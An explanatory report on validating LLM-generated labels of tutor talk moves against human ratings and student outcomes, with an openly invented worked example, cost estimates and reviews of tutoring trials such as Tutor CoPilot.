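Some indirect evidence suggests that people judge better when they can see separate measures. Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, worked with engineers choosing between chatbot responses for a digital textbook. When the engineers could see five separate metrics, they agreed more often and noticed teaching problems they had overlooked. They still had to weigh the trade-offs themselves, and the researchers concluded that no automated score could replace that judgement.

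### Four patterns of agreement and prediction

Keeping the results separate also helps a team find out what went wrong. Each combination of agreement and predictive validity results has several possible explanations, and a targeted audit can help distinguish them.

| Agreement | Prediction | Rival explanations | Audit that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | The label captures the construct; the raters and the model both respond to students' fluency; information about the outcome leaked into the transcripts | Compare sessions of students with the same tutor and prior score but very different labels; relabel transcripts without any mention of results |
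| High | Weak | The construct doesn't affect this outcome; the outcome measure is too noisy; the codebook misses what matters | Read the sessions of students whose scores were furthest from the forecast, mixed with ordinary sessions |
| Low | Strong | The model detects something that the raters miss; it labels a neighbouring quality; it tracks prior achievement | Have new experts relabel disputed turns, with the neighbouring quality as an option; compare disputed turns from students with similar prior scores |
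| Low | Weak | The codebook is vague; the model applies it badly; the transcript lacks the necessary evidence | Have new raters label some turns from the transcript alone and others with the recording |

High agreement with strong prediction is the best of the four combinations of agreement and prediction, but it can still mislead if tutors direct their questions mainly to fluent students who would have done well anyway. Even when two students have the same tutor and prior score, reviewers comparing them may notice that one spoke more confidently from the first minute.

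When agreement is high but prediction is weak, the most useful sessions to review are those with the largest prediction errors. Reviewers might find that students who did worse than expected had received many perfunctory requests, such as a "Why?" that the tutor answered two seconds later. The labels would be correct under the codebook, but the codebook would define the wrong thing to count. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated measures of talk moves like these capture their presence, not their quality. Hardy and Kim found that models whose lesson ratings agreed more with experts' were no better aligned with pupils' gains.

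When a label predicts well but agreement is low, the disagreement is still worth investigating because the label may be measuring something other than what it is named for. In the case of frustration labelled as confusion, new experts could read the disputed turns and choose between confusion, frustration, both and neither. If they mostly choose frustration, the company can still use the label to find students who are likely to struggle, as long as it renames the label. Otherwise, a tutor who reads "confused" may explain the sign rule again to a frustrated student who already knows it.

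When label agreement and predictive validity are both low, the weak prediction provides little evidence about the construct, because noisy labels can hide a real association. The team should improve the labels before concluding that the tutoring move doesn't matter.

### Three verdicts from the same results

The company now adds a predictive test using the 200 students' later test scores. It has people label every turn for 40 of the students, two from each tutor. The results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

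| Invented result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all turns that are real requests, corrected | 10.2% | 8.6% to 11.8% |
| Precision | 75% | 69% to 81% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.77 |
| Recall for students with high prior scores minus recall for those with low ones | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| Test points per extra percentage point of flagged turns, uncorrected | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
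| The same, corrected with the 40 students' human labels | 0.50 | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| Reduction in forecasting error for students of held-out tutors, from 11.2 points | 0.2 points | −0.1 to 0.5 |

The label passes for research on averages because the margin on the corrected rate is 1.6 percentage points, within the limit of 2. The company can report that its tutors ask for an explanation in about 10% of turns. If it compares students with high and low prior scores, it should correct each group's rate separately, since recall may differ between them by as much as 18 points.

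The company can't yet report that students who receive more requests do better, because the interval excludes zero only before correction. More reviewing would narrow the interval, but hand-labelling all 200 students' turns would still leave a margin of roughly 0.4, so the company mainly needs more students.

For feedback to tutors, the label is not accurate enough to use on its own because its precision is far below 90%. If each tutor saw three flagged turns chosen at random, only about 42% of tutors (0.75³) would see three correct examples. But 20 tutors need only 60 examples, and a person would find 60 correct ones by reading about 80 flagged turns, which takes perhaps an hour. The company can use the label if someone checks the examples this way. It should not also tell tutors how often they ask for explanations, because the 40-student audit contains only about 20 real requests per tutor,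 too few to show whether the model misses one tutor's style more than another's.

The label fails both tests for choosing individual students. With a reliability of 0.60, the standard error of a student's share is about 3 percentage points. A student measured at 5% could have an underlying rate as low as near zero or as high as 11%, which is above the average. Raising reliability to 0.80 would take about 270 turns per student instead of 100. The label also adds little to the forecast the company can already make from earlier scores.

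Camuffo and colleagues advise against using LLM labels at all for decisions about individuals that require human accountability, such as hiring and performance evaluation. Extra tutoring has lower stakes than a grade, but a teacher should still make the decision after reading the sessions. A company that does use labels about individuals can use a check from *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which recommends running the model on the same texts with names visible and with names hidden, then counting how often the label changes. That paper is about names that a model recognises from its training. A model is unlikely to recognise a student's name, but the name could still affect a label by suggesting something about the student's background.

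### Whether validity or outcomes should come first

The company tested its labels against human judgement before it looked at test scores, and researchers disagree about whether that order is necessary. Cohn and colleagues argue that researchers must show that a diagnosis represents a student's difficulty before they ask whether it improves learning. Thomas and colleagues were more flexible in 2025. After comparing LLM scores with multiple-choice results, they wrote that a team can determine predictive validity without having humans grade the open answers, though they wanted to combine this with other measures. The two positions are close, and Kirk Vanacore and René Kizilcec co-authored both Cohn and colleagues' paper and the 2026 paper by Thomas and colleagues.

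The argument for checking the diagnosis first is that people act on it. Reteaching an idea to a student who only slipped wastes time, and treating a real misconception as a slip leaves it in place. These harms may be too scattered to show up in an average test score, especially if most diagnoses are right. An outcome test also gives little information about what to fix. If scores don't improve, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or the tutor may have responded badly to a correct one. If scores do improve, another company still can't tell which part of the system to copy. Thomas and colleagues (2026) accept much of this, writing that crediting a gain to specific teaching constructs still requires evidence that the labels captured those constructs.

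Supporters of outcome evidence can reply that human judgement is often the weakest part of the comparison. Even Cohn and colleagues' two raters often disagreed at first. A team that has to wait for experts to agree on what a student was thinking may never get to test whether students learned. Later test scores avoid this problem, and many platforms already collect them. *Closing the Loop* calls better student learning the most rigorous test of a discovery made from educational data. Researchers have chosen a skill model because it predicted students' answers better, without first needing two raters to agree on a label. They redesigned a tutoring unit around that model, and students then reached mastery more efficiently.

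The right order of checks probably depends on whether anyone will act on the meaning of the label. A score used only to rank students by their risk of failing can go to a predictive test first, because it only has to forecast well. If a tutor will use a label to choose a remedy, reviewers need to check the diagnosis before the label is used with students. In either case, the company can run a predictive test on old data while its reviewers are still working, since that exposes no student to a wrong diagnosis.

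### Cost and a smaller version

A more practical objection is that all this checking takes too much work. Two researchers in Cohn and colleagues' study produced more than 500 labels over two weeks just to develop the codebook and prompt, and later spent about 90 minutes settling 29 disputes. If one label takes a minute, two readers need a combined 20 hours for the tutoring company's 600 turns and another 133 hours for the 4,000 turns in the student audit. One person could label the whole collection in about 333 hours. Outcome studies also require teachers' time and permission from schools.

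The objection is reasonable for a single collection of 20,000 turns. Hand-labelling them all might be better if the company never plans to label another session. But an audit doesn't have to grow with the collection. The same 600 turns would give similar precision for 2 million turns with the same mix of labels, while hand-labelling would cost 100 times as much. A company that only wants example turns for its tutors can also skip the student audit, which is the expensive part.

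A small project can narrow its claims to fit its budget. Suppose a teacher-researcher has 2,000 turns, of which the model flags 200. A reduced version might look like this:

- Write down one use and one failure condition.
- Try the codebook on 50 turns, revise it once, then freeze it.
- Read all 200 flagged turns and a random 100 of the others, mixed together and without labels.
- Have a second person read 60 of the 300.
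- Report the number of turns behind each figure, and make no claim about learning.

The reading takes about six hours. Since a person has checked every flagged turn, the researcher can remove the false flags and use the rest as examples. The estimate of missed moves is much less certain. Even if none turn up among the 100 unflagged turns checked, about 3% of all unflagged turns, or 54 turns, could still contain one. With 150 correct flags, recall could then be as low as 74%. The researcher can therefore quote and discuss the flagged turns but shouldn't treat them as a complete count.

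A project with three annotators could instead use the alternative annotator test, provided that the label is fairly common.

### What trials add

None of these checks can show what happens when someone acts on the label. A randomised trial can, because tutors are randomly assigned to receive a tool or advice, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. The trial's results also reflect how people respond, such as by misreading or ignoring a report.

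Such evidence is scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational LLM tutors.

| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An evaluation of teaching beyond whether answers were correct | 77 |
| A later outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| A direct measure of human learning | 10 |
| A test of transfer to new material or delayed retention | 1 |

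Adak and colleagues warn against reading these figures as failure rates, since some of the papers only set out to build a simulated student or an evaluation method. But only 10 of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy measured learning, even though they had more reason to.

The Tutor CoPilot trial is one of the better tests of AI support for human tutors. In a chat-based tutoring service, a tutor can press a button to see several replies suggested by GPT-4, each following a different teaching strategy, then edit, replace or ignore them. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 900 tutors to have the button or to work as usual. Of these, 783 taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 from one school district in the southern United States. The trial covered 4,136 sessions over about seven weeks in spring 2024.

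Pupils passed the short quiz that ends a lesson in 66% of sessions with the tool and 62% without it. Among lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without. The researchers had registered the end-of-year maths test as their outcome, but switched to session results because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. They found no significant effect on the end-of-year test. The main analysis may also understate the uncertainty, because it treated each pupil-tutor pair as a separate group although the trial randomized whole tutors. The result still held in the paper's alternative models.

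The trial also used the label "prompt student to explain", which is almost the same as the tutoring company's. Tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of doing this in a given message. The classifier for this label had an F1 of 0.89, but that figure may be too high because people made the reference labels by correcting GPT-4's drafts.

This one move probably did not produce the whole gain. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and about 3% asked for an explanation, so a 10% increase adds roughly one request every six sessions. The tool added about one quiz pass every 25 sessions. To account for all those passes, nearly one in four of the extra requests would have had to turn a fail into a pass. Clearer explanations, better hints or the extra training with the tool may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of offering the tool, not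 of using particular strategies.

Demszky and colleagues came closer to testing labels in a trial published in November 2026. It involved 1,030 volunteer tutors and 7,443 learners preparing for the maths section of the SAT, a US college admission test. After most sessions, tutors in the treatment groups received statistics about their talk and moments from their transcript that models had picked out as examples of a teaching move. About every other session, they also received suggestions written by GPT-4 Turbo. The control group received nothing.

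Tutors who received feedback drew out learners' ideas 8% more times per hour and built on them 9% more times. Learners expressed reasoning 15% more often. The increase in reasoning is the best evidence of the three because tutors never saw that measure, while the models used to count the other two moves were also used to select the examples in the feedback. Practice-test results, attendance and satisfaction did not change significantly. The average test score in the control group was 0.652, and the upper end of the interval around the effect was a gain of only about 0.003. Feedback reached only 78% of treated learner-sessions in the first course and 56% in the second, so full delivery might have had a somewhat larger effect.

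Interviews with 17 of the tutors suggest that the labels may have contributed little. Thirteen had never acted on the highlighted moments, the part of the feedback that depended most directly on the labels. Eleven recalled acting on the written suggestions. Three described the same change, from asking "any questions?" to asking "what questions do you have?" The researchers had put this advice in the prompt for every tutor, so a fixed tip sheet might have produced some of the same improvement.

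### A trial that would isolate the labels

To test whether the labels themselves help, a company could give every tutor the same kind of advice and vary only how it chooses the advice. Each week, a tutor would receive a short message about one of three moves: asking for explanations, building on a student's answer, or waiting longer for a reply. In one group, the company would use the labels to pick the move each tutor uses least. In a second group, it would choose messages the same way but then shuffle them randomly among the tutors, so that each gets advice meant for someone else. Both groups would receive each message equally often, but the advice would fit the tutor only in the first group.

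Any difference in learning between the groups then comes from the information in the labels. A third group with no messages would show how much the advice helps regardless of how well it fits the tutor. If the company can afford a fourth group, it could base those tutors' advice on labels assigned by people. If that advice helped and advice based on the model's labels did not, the model's errors would be the likely cause. All three moves are reasonable advice for any tutor, so the random group would lose little, though tutors should still know they are in an experiment.

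Before starting the trial, the company should check how much the labels change the advice. Adak and colleagues recommend this kind of test for AI tutors, which may estimate what a student knows and then not use the estimate. If, based on the labels, 80% of tutors would get the message about explanations and 10% would get each of the other two, about two-thirds of the random group would receive the right advice by chance. The trial would be unlikely to find a difference.

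The closest precedent is a trial with 269 trainee teachers in Germany, described in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026). Feedback adapted to their answers improved their reasoning slightly more than static feedback did. But the two kinds of feedback can differ in what they cover as well as in how well they fit the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

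The main obstacle to this trial is the number of sessions it needs. Accurate labels account for only part of a tool's effect, so the difference between groups may be small. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 62% to 64%, half of Tutor CoPilot's effect, would take about 9,000 sessions per group, and more once the analysis accounts for similarities between sessions with the same tutor. A large platform could run a trial of this size, but a company with 20 tutors couldn't.

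### When to repeat the checks

A validation result applies to one model, prompt, codebook and group of students, so changing any of them makes some of the evidence out of date.

| What changes | Checks to repeat | What the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | Edited turns, repeated runs, error rates by group, and the predictive test with the new labels | The human labels, if nobody used them to tune the prompt |
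| Prompt | The same checks, on turns that did not guide the revision | The human labels for those turns |
| Codebook | All of them, beginning with agreement between people | Transcripts and test scores |
| Students, tutors, subject or platform | Agreement between people, a fresh random audit, error rates by group and the predictive test | The codebook, as a starting point |

A new model version takes fairly little work to check. Suppose it changes 600 of the company's 20,000 labels. The other 19,400 turns have the same errors as before, so reviewers need only a random sample of the 600 to tell whether the total number of errors has fallen. If they prefer the new label 70% of the time, the new version corrects about 420 errors and introduces 180, and the estimated total falls from 1,040 to 800. The company should still check which errors are new, because 180 mistakes concentrated among one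 group of students could do more harm than the 420 they replaced. Some providers update a model without changing its name, so it also helps to relabel a fixed set of turns every month to catch such changes.

A new student population requires more validation, because the old human labels describe different conversations. Bernado and colleagues warn that the ready-made classifiers in their toolkit, all trained on one collection of lessons, may not be valid in settings that differ much from it. Thomas and colleagues have challenged researchers to build classifiers of tutor moves whose AUC or correlation falls by less than 0.1 when applied to other tutoring datasets. A company could use that as a provisional limit when it expands from middle-school algebra to another subject, but it should also compare the drop between groups of students.

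Even a change in how students communicate can matter. In Demszky and colleagues' sessions, learners contributed 12% of the spoken words but 85% of the words in the chat, and one tutor complained that the feedback left out the chat. Less than 1% of all words were typed, so omitting them hardly affected the overall balance of talk. On a platform where students type most of their explanations, the same model would miss much of what it was meant to label.
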